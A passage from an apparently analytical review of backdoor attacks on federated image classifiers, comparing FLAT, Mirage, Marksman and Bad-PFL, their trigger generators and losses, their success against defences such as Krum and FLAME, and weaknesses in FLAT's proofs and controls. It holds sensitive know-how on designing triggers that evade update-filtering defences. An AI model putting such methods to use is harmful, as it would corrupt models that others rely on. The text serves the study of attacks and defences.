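They traced the conflict to the model's internal features. Ordinary attacks tend to place triggered images outside the region that clean images of the target class occupy. Separate attackers often use the same spare neurons for this, so their triggered images end up close together even though the targets differ. When one attacker needs a neuron to lead to "ship" and another needs the same neuron to lead to "dog", the shared model can't satisfy both. Choosing rarely updated weights, as IBA does, could make such conflicts more likely, because every attacker would look for the same weights.

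A conditional generator avoids this conflict within one client. The client trains its local model on all the targets together, so a change that helps "ship" but ruins "dog" raises the total loss. Two groups with separate generators would not share a loss in this way. Venomancer also passes on the best generator, which keeps its malicious clients from drifting toward incompatible triggers. This may partly explain why passing on the generator stabilises training.

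Li and colleagues found that A3FL reduced the interference because its simulated unlearning pushes each attacker toward distinct features. But those features lie further from the clean data, which makes the attack easier for defences such as BackdoorIndicator to detect. Their own attack, Mirage, instead tries to place triggered images inside the target class's normal region.

Each attacker freezes the global model's feature layers and trains a small detector on top of them to separate clean images of the target class from triggered images of other classes. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until the detector classifies the triggered images as clean, and repeats both steps. A second objective pushes each triggered image's features away from those of the original image and toward the target class. The aim is to leave fewer images near the edge of the target class's region, where a later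 change in the model could move them out.

Since clean images of different classes already occupy different regions, attackers with different targets no longer compete for the same features. In the version published at the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference, Li and colleagues report an average ASR above 97%, and above 90% after 900 rounds. Each Mirage attacker still has a single target fixed before training. Several attackers together can cover several classes, but none can choose a new class when using the trigger.

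## What does a random latent code add?

Marksman and Venomancer produce only one trigger for a given image and target class. Adding a latent code lets the generator produce many. The attacker draws a new list of random numbers, the latent code, each time and gives it to the generator with the image and target class, so many different perturbations can make the model classify the same picture of a dog as a "ship".

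Centralized backdoor attacks used random latent codes before federated ones did. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained a trigger network, c-BaN, together with a centrally trained classifier. c-BaN takes a random vector and a target class and returns a small square patch, which the attacker puts at one of several positions in the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost every time for all ten targets, and the backdoored model was 92% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. But c-BaN doesn't take the image as input, so it cannot adapt the patch to each image.

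In *FLAT* (FL Arbitrary-Target Attack), an August 2025 preprint, Nguyen, Doan and Wong attacked a federated model by combining a latent code with a generator that takes the image as input. They call this combination new among federated backdoor attacks and do not cite c-BaN. FLAT directly continues Doan's earlier work on Marksman and Venomancer.

### How FLAT makes a trigger

The triggered image is

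$$x + \epsilon\,G(x,t,z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $t$ is now the target class and $z$ is the latent code. The code has 64 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for the other datasets.

The generator $G$ is a U-Net, a neural network that here takes five layers of numbers as input, each with the height and width of the image. For a colour image, the first three layers hold the red, green and blue values. FLAT computes the fourth from the target's embedding and the fifth from the latent code. The first half of the U-Net shrinks these layers step by step into a compact summary, and the second half enlarges the summary back to the size of the image. Direct links between the halves carry over fine detail that the summary would lose. A final function keeps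 every output between −1 and 1, and multiplying by $\epsilon$ then limits the change to any pixel in a CIFAR-10 image to 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels.

A malicious client trains the generator on its own data. For each image in a batch, it draws a random wrong class as the target and a new random code, adds the perturbation the generator produces from them to the image, and adjusts the generator. It also trains its copy of the shared model on the triggered images. Unlike IBA, FLAT places no constraint on the length or direction of the model update. The description of the method includes no step in which malicious clients compare or merge their generators, whereas Venomancer has one.

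### What the generator's loss rewards

With $\delta$ for the perturbation $\epsilon\,G(x,t,z)$, the generator minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,t\big) \;+\; 0.5\,d(x,\,x+\delta) \;-\; 0.2\,\lVert \delta_i-\delta_j\rVert_2$$

The first term, the attack loss, is low when the model assigns the triggered image to the target class. The second, the stealth loss, penalises the distance $d$ between the clean and the triggered image. The third, the diversity loss, measures how far apart the perturbations are for each pair of triggered images in a batch that share a target. Because of the minus sign, larger distances between perturbations lower the total loss.

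Without the third term, training favors a generator that ignores the code. Suppose two perturbations work for one image and target. The model gives the target a probability of 95% with perturbation A and 90% with B, so the attack losses are 0.05 and 0.11. A generator that always returns A has a loss of 0.05, while one that returns A or B with equal probability, depending on the code, has an average loss of 0.08.

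Suppose A and B are equally long and 0.6 apart. Two random draws differ half the time, so the average distance between them is 0.3, and the diversity loss subtracts 0.2 times that, or 0.06. This reduces the varying generator's total to 0.02, below the 0.05 of the generator that always returns A. With the diversity loss, a varying generator therefore has the lower total as long as its additional triggers work nearly as well as the best one.

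Generators that ignore their random input are a well-known problem in image synthesis. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) attributes this to the generator's other input, which has more dimensions than the random vector and a strong structure of its own. In FLAT, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the latent code has 64. Salem and colleagues saw the same problem with backdoor triggers when they trained a version of their network without the target input on MNIST. It produced nearly identical patches for every random vector, which they expected because no term in the loss rewarded variety. They got different patches by adding dropout after the last layer, which switches off random parts of the network.

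Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a remedy for image generators that resembles FLAT's diversity loss. They reward the generator for making this quantity large:

$$\min\left(\frac{\lVert G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\rVert}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert},\ \kappa\right)$$

The cap $\kappa$ keeps the ratio from growing without limit. Both outputs come from the same input $x$, so a generator that ignores its code has a ratio of zero. Yang and colleagues checked the result by giving trained generators the same input with different codes and measuring how different the output images looked. On a task that turns building layouts into photographs, the measure rose from 0.01 without the added term to 0.18 with it.

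FLAT's diversity loss lacks this safeguard. It compares perturbations for different images in a batch, so a generator that ignores $z$ but fits each perturbation to its image gets the same reward for producing different perturbations. If the best triggers for two dog pictures are 0.6 apart, that distance counts as diversity even though the code did not affect it. The loss directly encourages variation from image to image, which Nguyen and Tran had already pursued with a diversity loss in 2020. Marksman's triggers also vary from image to image.

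One could test whether FLAT's generator uses its code by holding the image and target fixed, drawing many codes and measuring how much the perturbation changes. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this measurement. They write that the attacker can generate "a virtually infinite family of unique triggers", but infinitely many codes could still produce triggers that are not noticeably different.

FLAT's evidence for diversity is a set of t-SNE plots in which its triggered images are scattered among the clean ones, while Marksman's form one tight group. The plots show the model's response to whole images, so the scatter could come entirely from differences between the images rather than from the latent code. One plot is also hard to reconcile with the attack's success. Its triggered images all target a single class, yet many lie within the clusters of other classes. If the model's last layers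 placed them there, the model would assign them to those other classes. Either the plot shows an earlier layer or the two-dimensional projection distorts the distances.

### How many attackers took part?

The experiments split each dataset among 100 clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The server sampled 10 clients in each of 400 rounds, and each client trained for two passes over its data. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

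The number of attackers is ambiguous. After describing the random selection of 10 clients from 100, the paper states, "Among these, 4 clients (4% of the total) are assumed to be malicious." "These" could refer to the 10 selected clients or to all 100.

| | 4 malicious clients among the 100 | 4 malicious clients among every 10 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates per round | 0.4 on average | 4 |
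| Rounds with at least one | About 35% | All |
| Malicious updates in 400 rounds | About 160 | 1,600 |
| Share of the average | 4% overall | 40% |

The paper refers to the DBA and IBA experiments for its settings, but this does not resolve the question because DBA had four attackers taking part together, whereas IBA had one attacker every tenth round.

The two readings describe very different attacks. If four of every ten updates are malicious, the attacker is close to a majority in every round. Krum's guarantee no longer applies, because it requires $2f+2<m$, and with $f=4$ malicious updates out of $m=10$ both sides equal 10. High scores against robust aggregation would be unsurprising. If only 4 in 100 clients are malicious, about two rounds in three have no attacker at all, and the same scores would be a much stronger result. The final score would also depend on how recently the server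 had selected a malicious client.

### Results with and without defences

Without a defence, FLAT's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, compared with 90.2% for Marksman. Clean accuracy was 82.1% under FLAT and 82.5% with no attack. FLAT also had a higher ASR than Marksman on MNIST (96.2% vs. 93.0%), Fashion-MNIST (95.1% vs. 91.7%) and Tiny ImageNet (82.3% vs. 77.5%). On CIFAR-10, its ASR varied little across target classes, from 93.5% for the hardest to 96.3% for the easiest.

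The gaps were much larger under defences. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 in per cent. BadNets is the fixed patch, "Blended" is the faint pattern of Chen and colleagues, and "FLAT, one target" is a version of FLAT in which every trigger has the same target class.

| Attack | None | Krum | RFA | Median | Trimmed mean | RFLBAT | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.3 | 35.1 | 41.2 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
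| Blended | 81.7 | 42.6 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 47.1 | 21.9 | 18.4 |
| IBA | 89.4 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| Marksman | 90.2 | 61.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
| FLAT, one target | 91.2 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| FLAT, any target | 94.7 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 61.3 |

RFLBAT and FLAME, the two defences that discard whole groups of updates, reduced FLAT's success rate the most. On Tiny ImageNet, they reduced it to 45.6% and 48.4%. On these figures, the filters stop a large share of the attack, although a 61.3% attack success rate would still be a serious failure for a defence.

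Nguyen and colleagues stress that FLAT's lead over Marksman grows with the strength of the defence, from 21.6 percentage points under Krum to 26.4 under RFLBAT, and conclude that varied triggers matter more as defences improve. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because Marksman already succeeds 90.2% of the time without a defence, which leaves little room for improvement. Measured by the relative reduction in failures, FLAT's advantage is about the same with a strong defence as with none. Without a defence, FLAT fails on 46% fewer triggered images than Marksman (5.3% against 9.8%), compared with 56% fewer under Krum, 43% under RFLBAT and 42% under FLAME.

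The single-target version does worse than the version with all ten targets, by 3.5 points without a defence and 9.6 under FLAME. This is also odd, since a single target should be easier when the generator and the model have only one association to learn instead of ten. Nguyen and colleagues take the difference as a sign that conditioning on the target itself improves the attack. They do not test this, and it conflicts with the usual experience that the same poisoned data is less effective when spread over more targets.

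The comparison with Marksman can't isolate the latent code's effect either, because the two attacks differ in their losses as well as their inputs. Marksman's loss rewards a larger total change to the image, while FLAT's penalises it. Venomancer would have been a closer comparison, since Nguyen and colleagues designed it for federated training and also penalised visible changes, but it is not among the baselines.

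### What happens when parts are removed

An ablation experiment removes one component at a time. Here are the results on CIFAR-10 without a defence. The last column gives the average length ($\ell_2$ norm) of the perturbation.

| Version | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLAT | 94.7 | 82.1 | 0.45 |
| No diversity loss | 92.1 | 82.2 | 0.48 |
| No stealth loss | 95.5 | 81.9 | 1.23 |
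| No latent code | 90.5 | 82.3 | 0.61 |

Removing the code lowers FLAT's score by 4.2 points, almost exactly to Marksman's 90.2%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the code is useful. The code may help because random variation during training works like data augmentation. A local model trained on many perturbations for each image and target may learn to respond to a range of them, and the attack would then depend less on one exact pattern after the server averages the weights. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

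The other rows are harder to interpret. If the generator did not use its code without the diversity loss, removing the loss and removing the code should have much the same effect. But the results differ by 1.6 points, and the perturbations by 0.13 in length. The generator may make some use of the code even without the loss, or two training runs with identical settings may differ by that much. The paper gives one figure for each version and no spread over repeated runs, so there is no way to tell.

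Removing the stealth loss raises attack success by only 0.8 points but nearly triples the length of the trigger perturbation, from 0.45 to 1.23. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.45 changes each value by about 0.008, or 2 brightness levels, and a length of 1.23 changes each by nearly 6 levels.

Even 1.23 is smaller than the loss as written would suggest. Without the stealth loss, making every perturbation longer increases the distances between them, so the diversity loss keeps rewarding growth until the pixels reach their limit of 0.1, which gives a length of 5.5. With the stealth loss, the penalty for growth outweighs the reward. Perturbations of length $r$ can be at most about $1.41r$ apart on average, which lowers the total loss by $0.28r$, while the stealth penalty adds $0.5r$ if $d$ is also the $\ell_2$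 distance. Training without the stealth loss may have ended before the perturbations reached a length of 5.5. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

All these ablations ran without a defence, so they don't test the claim that matters most for security, that the latent code helps the attack get past FLAME and RFLBAT. FLAT leads Marksman by more than 26 points under these defences, but nobody has run FLAT without its code under either one. The version without the code matches Marksman when there is no defence, but it could do much better than Marksman under FLAME because of its fainter triggers or its different generator. Testing that version under both defences would show how much of the lead comes from the code.

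### The proofs

Nguyen and colleagues also offer formal guarantees of diversity, stealth and success. None of them supports the conclusion that they draw from it.

Proposition 1 concerns diversity. It assumes that the generator is Lipschitz in $z$, meaning that for some number $L$ and any two codes,

$$\lVert G(x,t,z_1)-G(x,t,z_2)\rVert_2 \;\le\; L\,\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert_2$$

From this it concludes that, on average,

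$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(x,t,z_1)-G(x,t,z_2)\rVert_2 \;\ge\; L\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert_2$$

The proposition reverses the Lipschitz inequality. A Lipschitz condition sets a maximum distance between two triggers but no minimum. A generator whose output does not depend on $z$ satisfies the condition for any positive $L$, including $L=1$, because the distance between its triggers is always 0. Two random codes of 64 numbers are about 11.3 apart on average, so with $L=1$ the proposition would guarantee a diversity of at least about 11.3 for a generator that has none.

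To get from this upper bound to a lower bound, the proof relies on the claim that training on the diversity loss pushes the Lipschitz inequality toward equality. But the Lipschitz assumption only limits how far apart triggers can be, so the claim would at best show that training approaches that limit. A lower bound would need the opposite assumption, that triggers differ by at least some fixed multiple of the distance between their codes. FLAT's generator can't satisfy that for all codes, because the perturbation budget limits the distance between two triggers, while two normally distributed codes can be any distance apart.

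Yang and colleagues correctly prove a more modest statement. For a fixed input, the ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their codes is at most the generator's average steepness along the straight line between the codes. So if training raises this ratio, the generator must respond to the code somewhere along that line. The result applies to their loss, which holds the input fixed, but not to FLAT's, which compares different images.

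Proposition 2 states that the average change to the image is at most $C/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the stealth loss and $C$ is a constant. The published proof only assumes that the total loss is bounded. A better argument compares the best generator with one that returns no perturbation, whose stealth and diversity losses are both zero. The best generator's total loss can't be higher than this one's, so lower attack loss and greater diversity must offset any stealth loss, and they can offset only a limited amount.

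The bound, however, is too loose to be useful at FLAT's settings. If the model gives the target a probability of one in a thousand on an unaltered image, the attack loss there is 6.9, and diversity can contribute at most 2.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound then limits the average perturbation length to about 18, but the perturbation budget already keeps it below 5.6.

Nguyen and colleagues present the proposition under the heading "Formal Robustness to Detection", but it limits only how much the image changes, and the server never sees the image during training. Krum, FLAME and the other defences in their tests examine the update. A fainter trigger could even make the update easier to detect, because the weights must change more for the model to respond to it.

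According to Theorem 1, suitable parameters exist for which the attack succeeds with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof defines the best possible trigger function and concludes that the attack nearly always succeeds because a large enough network can approximate that function. But the proof doesn't establish that the best possible trigger succeeds, and for a given classifier and a small budget, that trigger may do very little. The theorem also requires a "sufficiently small" $\epsilon$, which makes success less likely, since the trigger vanishes as $\epsilon$ shrinks and the model goes back to giving the correct label. The version in the main text assumes that the classifier and generator have enough capacity and that training reaches the optimum, which is close to assuming the result.

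The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose the classifier's weights, although the server computes them from updates that the attacker only partly supplies. A corollary on training speed assumes that the attack loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which is not true of a deep network's loss.

### Do varied triggers escape trigger detection?

The main argument for a latent code is that many defences look for a repeated pattern, so a trigger that never repeats leaves them no pattern to detect. Trigger inversion and input checks work roughly this way, but FLAT's tests include neither, and all six defences they do include compare updates.

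Nguyen and colleagues suggest that variety among triggers lets poisoned updates blend in with honest ones. An update combines the effects of training on thousands of images, so the server can't determine from it whether the triggers were alike. Variety could still affect the update indirectly. Learning to respond to many triggers might spread the change more thinly over the weights, or it might require a larger change than a single pattern would. The paper contains no measurements of the updates that would settle this.

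The closest evidence on trigger detection comes from Salem and colleagues, who tested c-BaN against several detectors in central training. The results were mixed:

- Neural Cleanse judged all the backdoored models to be clean. Salem and colleagues give two reasons, that the triggers vary and that every class is a target. Marksman, which has no latent code, also escaped Neural Cleanse, so the second reason may be enough.
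- STRIP failed for some target classes. For those, the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped, after Salem and colleagues had halved the strength of the patches during training to make them more sensitive to blending.
- Februus, which finds the most influential region of an image and paints over it, lowered the ASR from 100% to about 72%. For a fixed patch it lowered it to 0.25%.
- MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones, recognised the c-BaN model in 98% of its trained versions. This fell to 2% only when the attacker trained the backdoor against a copy of the detector.

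Random triggers thus helped against Februus, but they did not hide the backdoor from a detector that examined the whole model. These triggers were visible patches, and the attacker fully controlled the model's training. FLAT's faint perturbations may do better or worse against these defenses.

Salem and colleagues also point out that if an input check rejects a triggered image, an attacker using random codes can draw a new code and try the same image again. A deterministic generator would produce the same rejected image every time. If a check catches 90% of triggers and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one trigger through. The benefit depends on the triggers differing enough for the check to accept some and reject others, and nobody has measured this in FLAT. The attacker must also be able to submit repeated queries and see which ones the system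 accepts.

### What is missing from the evidence

FLAT's results lack a clean-model control, which would apply the same kind of trigger to a model trained without malicious clients. The results list an ASR of 0.0% for "No Attack" on every dataset and under every defence, but these zeros can't come from such a control and are probably placeholders. A CIFAR-10 model with 82.5% clean accuracy misclassifies 17.5% of ordinary images. If the target is a randomly chosen wrong class, the model will assign about a ninth of those misclassified images, or 1.9% of all images, to it without any trigger.

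The omission matters because a generator can fool an honestly trained model. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) for the idea of conditional generation, and that paper attacks models without poisoning them. *AI-GAN* (2020) reports that its generator made a clean CIFAR-10 model choose the attacker's class 95.39% of the time on average, with no pixel changing by more than 8 brightness levels. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) tests the same generator and reports that it can handle different target classes at once. FLAT lets each pixel change by up to three times as much as AI-GAN does, although its average perturbation is fainter than that limit suggests. FLAT's 94.7% therefore does not by itself establish that the model contains a backdoor.

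Some of the baseline figures also look unusual. With no attack, Krum lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 points, even though it applies a single client's update per round and lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points in Venomancer's tests.

Nguyen and colleagues name several limitations of FLAT. Training a generator on every malicious client takes far more computation than stamping a patch on images. The triggers depend on the attacker's local data, so a client with few images or a skewed set may produce weak ones. The attacker must also carefully tune the weights of the stealth and diversity losses. Finally, FLAT's updates may still have statistical anomalies that a defence could find by analysing the geometry of the updates. FLAME and RFLBAT analyse this geometry, and they reduced FLAT's success the most of the defences tested.

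The preprint says the code will be released upon publication. As of early October 2026, no code, revised version or independent replication of FLAT seems to have appeared.

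## Is the model backdoored, or is the generator making adversarial examples?

The first time a malicious client takes part in IBA or FTA, it trains its generator against a clean global model. If the generator already fools that model, its outputs are ordinary adversarial examples, and the model has no backdoor. An attack success rate (ASR) measured at the end of the attack doesn't separate this existing weakness from any backdoor the malicious clients planted.

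### Triggers that worked before the attack

Dao and colleagues found this problem while benchmarking attacks. They start each attack from a model that honest clients have already trained to convergence, so the attacker fits its first trigger to a clean model. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had begun to poison its local model. They conclude that these triggers work as universal adversarial perturbations, which the model has learned as features of the target class.

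A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify most of the images to which someone adds it. For a target class $\tau$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,\tau\big)$$

where the weights $w$ come from honest training. Such perturbations exist because a classifier learns any pattern that helps it recognise a class, including faint ones that people don't notice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, cite work by Ilyas and others from 2019 that traced adversarial perturbations to these patterns. If some faint texture is common in photographs of ships, the model treats it as evidence for "ship", and adding it to a picture of a dog supplies the same evidence. IBA's perturbations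 differ from image to image, so they are not universal in the strict sense, but they can exploit the same patterns.

A better generator might do more than 60%, as AI-GAN did on a clean CIFAR-10 model.

Other triggers seem to depend almost entirely on poisoning. On FEMNIST, whose small greyscale images give the attacker fewer pixel values to change, A3FL's learned patch averaged 60.1% under plain averaging but 3.4% under Krum and 0.2% under RLR. The attacker kept fitting the patch to the current model in all three cases, so the patch had little effect by itself once the defence stopped the poisoning. Dao and colleagues suggest instead that RLR works because reversing malicious updates breaks the link between the target class and its adversarial features, but this can't explain the result under Krum, which doesn't reverse updates.

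### The clean-model control

Experimenters can measure poisoning's contribution with a clean-model control, which tests the same kind of trigger on a model trained without malicious clients. If the trigger's attack success rate is 60% on the clean model and 100% on the attacked one, poisoning accounts for 40 percentage points.

To measure how much poisoning contributes to the attack, the experimenter has to retrain the generator against the clean model before comparing success rates. Suppose that the generator from the attacked run scores 100% on the poisoned model but only 25% on the clean model, because it was trained against different weights. An attacker who skipped the poisoning would have trained the generator against the clean model and scored 60%. Poisoning therefore accounts for 40 of the 75 points of difference, and the other 35 come from using a badly fitted generator. The perturbation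 budget, the attacker's images and the amount of generator training should be the same in both cases. The clean model should come from an equally long federated run in which the malicious clients train honestly.

Huang and colleagues report that Marksman's triggers do not make clean classifiers err, and they attribute this to a link that exists only between Marksman's generator and the classifier trained with it. This is good evidence that the poisoned classifier learned something new, but we can't infer from it how well a generator of the same design would work if it were trained against a clean classifier, which an attacker could do without poisoning.

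FLAT's "No Attack" row of 0.0% can't serve as the control either, for the reasons already given.

### How much poisoning added

Huang and colleagues did make the comparison, for a centrally trained model. Their attacker can add images to the training set but can't touch the training itself. It trains its own clean classifier and uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial examples, to push images toward a target class $\tau$. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $a$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and then cuts the result back to the budget:

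$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k - a\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^k),\,\tau)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker puts some of these images into the training set, labelled with their targets, and later makes new triggers in the same way to use the backdoor. Huang and colleagues call these triggers "positive" because they already move a clean model toward the target, whereas a patch in the corner is "neutral".

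In this comparison, clean classifiers predicted the attacker's target for 40.89% to 75.52% of the images, and poisoned classifiers did so for 81.57% to 96.82%. Poisoning raised the rate by 34.35 percentage points on average, but the attack would often have worked without it.

Poisoning could add less to an attack's success in federated learning. Huang and colleagues' attacker has to compute triggers on a stand-in classifier and hope they transfer to the victim's. A federated client receives the victim's actual weights, so its triggers should succeed more often on a clean model, leaving less for poisoning to add. In Hao and colleagues' multi-target federated attack, for example, poisoning added only about 11 points.

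Varying the amount of poisoned data is a rougher test. Qiao and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of FTA's training images from 20% to 1%, or about 3 images in a batch of 256. The attack remained effective on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but became much weaker on FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet. If FTA's generator were only making adversarial examples, the amount of poisoned data shouldn't matter, so on the last two datasets the attack must have planted something in the model. The CIFAR-10 result fits either explanation, because FTA might need only a few poisoned images or none.

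### Bad-PFL: natural features as the trigger

*Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a federated attack designed to rely on the target class's natural features. The paper studies personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with its own version of the model. In some methods, such as Ditto, each client trains a separate model, with a penalty to keep it near the global one. In others, clients share only part of the model. FedBN keeps the batch normalisation layers private (these rescale the signals between layers), and FedRep keeps the final classification layers private.

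Personalisation had seemed to protect against backdoors, and Fan and colleagues first examined why. In three methods of the first kind, Neurotoxin's fixed trigger had an average ASR of 93.12% on the global model but 72.73% on the personalised models. Without the penalty that ties the two models together, the ASR on the personalised models fell to 11.68%. In FedRep, the shared layers carried the backdoor, but the private layers had never learned to connect it to the target. When they trained only the private layers on triggered images for one pass, the ASR rose from 28.41% to 98.72%. A real attacker can't do this, because those layers stay with honest clients.

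Fan and colleagues therefore wanted a trigger that honest clients would teach their own models to recognise. Every client with pictures of ships trains its private layers to connect the features of ships with the label "ship". If the trigger consists of those features, the attacker doesn't need access to the private layers.

The Bad-PFL trigger is the sum of two perturbations:

$$T(x) = x + \epsilon\,G_\xi(x) + \sigma\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x),\,y)\big)$$

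The generator $G_\xi$ produces the first perturbation, which adds features of the target class. The second, called disruptive noise, moves each pixel in the direction that makes the correct label $y$ less likely. It is a one-step adversarial example, which the attacker has to compute for every image using a copy of the global model. The limits on the two perturbations, $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$, are both 4 brightness levels, so a pixel can change by at most 8. The perturbations have the same sign in only about 26% of pixels. Elsewhere they partly cancel, and the total change stays within 4 levels.

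The malicious clients share one generator. When the server selects a malicious client, it first trains the generator on the current global model. The client then trains its local model on clean and triggered images, with a weight of 0.2 on the triggered ones, and sends the update.

The experiments had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and ran for 1,000 rounds with 10 clients selected at random in each. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, on the clients' personalised CIFAR-10 models. It compares the attack with six others that use hand-made triggers, including DBA and Neurotoxin. It also includes FedAvg, which has no personalisation, for comparison.

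| Training method | Best rival | Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 97.33 | 99.88 |
| Ditto | 79.20 | 94.12 |
| FedBN | 59.48 | 82.22 |
| FedRep | 28.41 | 97.95 |
| FedPAC | 82.10 | 99.10 |

On CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Bad-PFL had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 93.96% with every personalisation method tested. Fan and colleagues also trained a separate generator for each CIFAR-10 class, which let the attacker choose the target. The ASR fell by less than 2 points, so an attacker can target any class without a conditional generator, at least with ten classes.

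Both perturbations contribute, but the generator matters far more. Without the generator, the ASR was 13.74% under FedBN and 12.82% under FedRep, because the noise pushes an image away from its own class but not toward any particular other class. Without the noise, the ASR was 68.56% under FedBN and 79.32% under FedRep.

### Does Bad-PFL need to poison anything?

Fan and colleagues say that Bad-PFL exploits "inherent backdoors within both the global and personalized models themselves", which they argue any model trained on natural data will contain. If they are right, honest clients' training creates the weakness, and the malicious updates at most strengthen it.

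One experiment supports the claim that the generator finds real features of the target class. Three new models were trained from scratch and tested on clean images of that class. With ordinary training, accuracy was 80.30%. It fell to 6.70% when disruptive noise was added to all the training images of the class, because the model could no longer learn what the class looks like. When the generator's perturbations were added as well as the noise, accuracy rose to 39.10%. The generator came from an earlier attacked run, yet its perturbations helped a new model recognise clean images, so they must contain something that real members of the class share.

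Bad-PFL's resistance to retraining is further evidence for this. After clients fine-tuned their FedRep models on their own clean data for about three passes, Bad-PFL's ASR fell from 97.95% to 97.01%, while Neurotoxin's fell from 28.41% to 16.24%. In another test, clients replaced their final layers with new ones trained on clean data, and Bad-PFL's ASR was still 88.82%, compared with 49.31% for IBA. No malicious client helped train the new layers, so they must have learned from honest data to connect the trigger's features with the target class, although poisoning may have strengthened those features in the shared layers below.

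Other results suggest that poisoning does contribute. When the server took the median of the clients' weights instead of the mean, Bad-PFL's ASR fell from 82.22% to 50.52% under FedBN, and from 97.95% to 77.21% under FedRep. If the median removed most of the poison, these lower figures may roughly estimate what the trigger could do alone. The estimate is rough because the median also changes how honest clients' weights enter the model. Varying the number of attackers gave mixed results. Under FedRep, the ASR was 85.87% with 10 malicious clients among 200 and 98.48% with 20, which suggests that more poison helped. Yet Fan and colleagues also report 94.01% with a single malicious client among 100.

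Fan and colleagues tested models that nobody had attacked, but only with the fixed triggers of two older attacks, which scored about 10.6%, roughly the target class's share of the images. They don't report the same test for Bad-PFL's own trigger. They varied the weight on triggered images from 0.1 to 0.5 but never set it to zero. At zero, the malicious client would train its local model honestly while still training the generator, which would provide the missing clean-model control. Their code is public, so this control should be easy to run.

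### What should count as a backdoor?

*Beyond Corner Patches* defines a backdoor attack as one that "implants a hidden behavior into a model", so a response that the model had before the attack doesn't qualify. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) instead says that a backdoor trigger, unlike an adversarial example, should be independent of both the input and the model, so that one trigger makes any poisoned model err on any image. A white patch meets this standard, but IBA, FTA and Bad-PFL don't, because their triggers depend on the image and the attacker fits them to a particular model.

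Fan and colleagues also use "backdoor" for natural weaknesses. By that definition, every ordinary image classifier has backdoors, and calling a model backdoored no longer implies that anyone tampered with its training. *SPA* (2025), another federated attack, combines natural weaknesses with tampering. It searches for noise at the edge of the target class in the global model's feature space, because such noise already shifts predictions toward the target, and then trains the model to place triggered images even closer to that class.

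There is also a theoretical connection. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which introduced the Edge-case attack, proves that a model open to adversarial examples is also open to training-time backdoors under mild conditions. A single layer shows the basic idea. If a layer multiplies the input $x$ by weights $W$, then changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $W\delta$. An attacker can get the same output for the unaltered input by changing the weights instead:

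$$\left(W + \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x \;=\; W(x+\delta)$$

The smaller a change to the input, the smaller the change to the weights that can have the same effect. A model that small input changes can fool is therefore easier to backdoor, though a real attacker must also avoid spoiling its output for other inputs. The theorem doesn't show that a generator's success against such a model comes from a backdoor.

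It seems most useful to reserve "backdoor" for the part of the ASR that depends on malicious training, which the clean-model control measures. The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the model, because backdoors and adversarial examples need different repairs, although the harm from a misread stop sign is the same either way.

### Why would an attacker still poison?

Every client receives the global model and can train a generator on it locally while sending honest updates. No defence that examines updates could detect this. Poisoning the model risks detection, so it is worthwhile only if it adds something the generator can't achieve alone.

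The best-supported gain from poisoning is a higher ASR, which Huang and colleagues found rose by 34 points. Poisoning might also let the attacker use fainter triggers, because training can make the model more sensitive to them. Testing this would require lowering the perturbation budget step by step on both a clean and an attacked model. The federated studies lowered it only on attacked models. For example, Bad-PFL had an ASR of 54.92% under FedRep when the generator was limited to one brightness level and the noise was kept at four.

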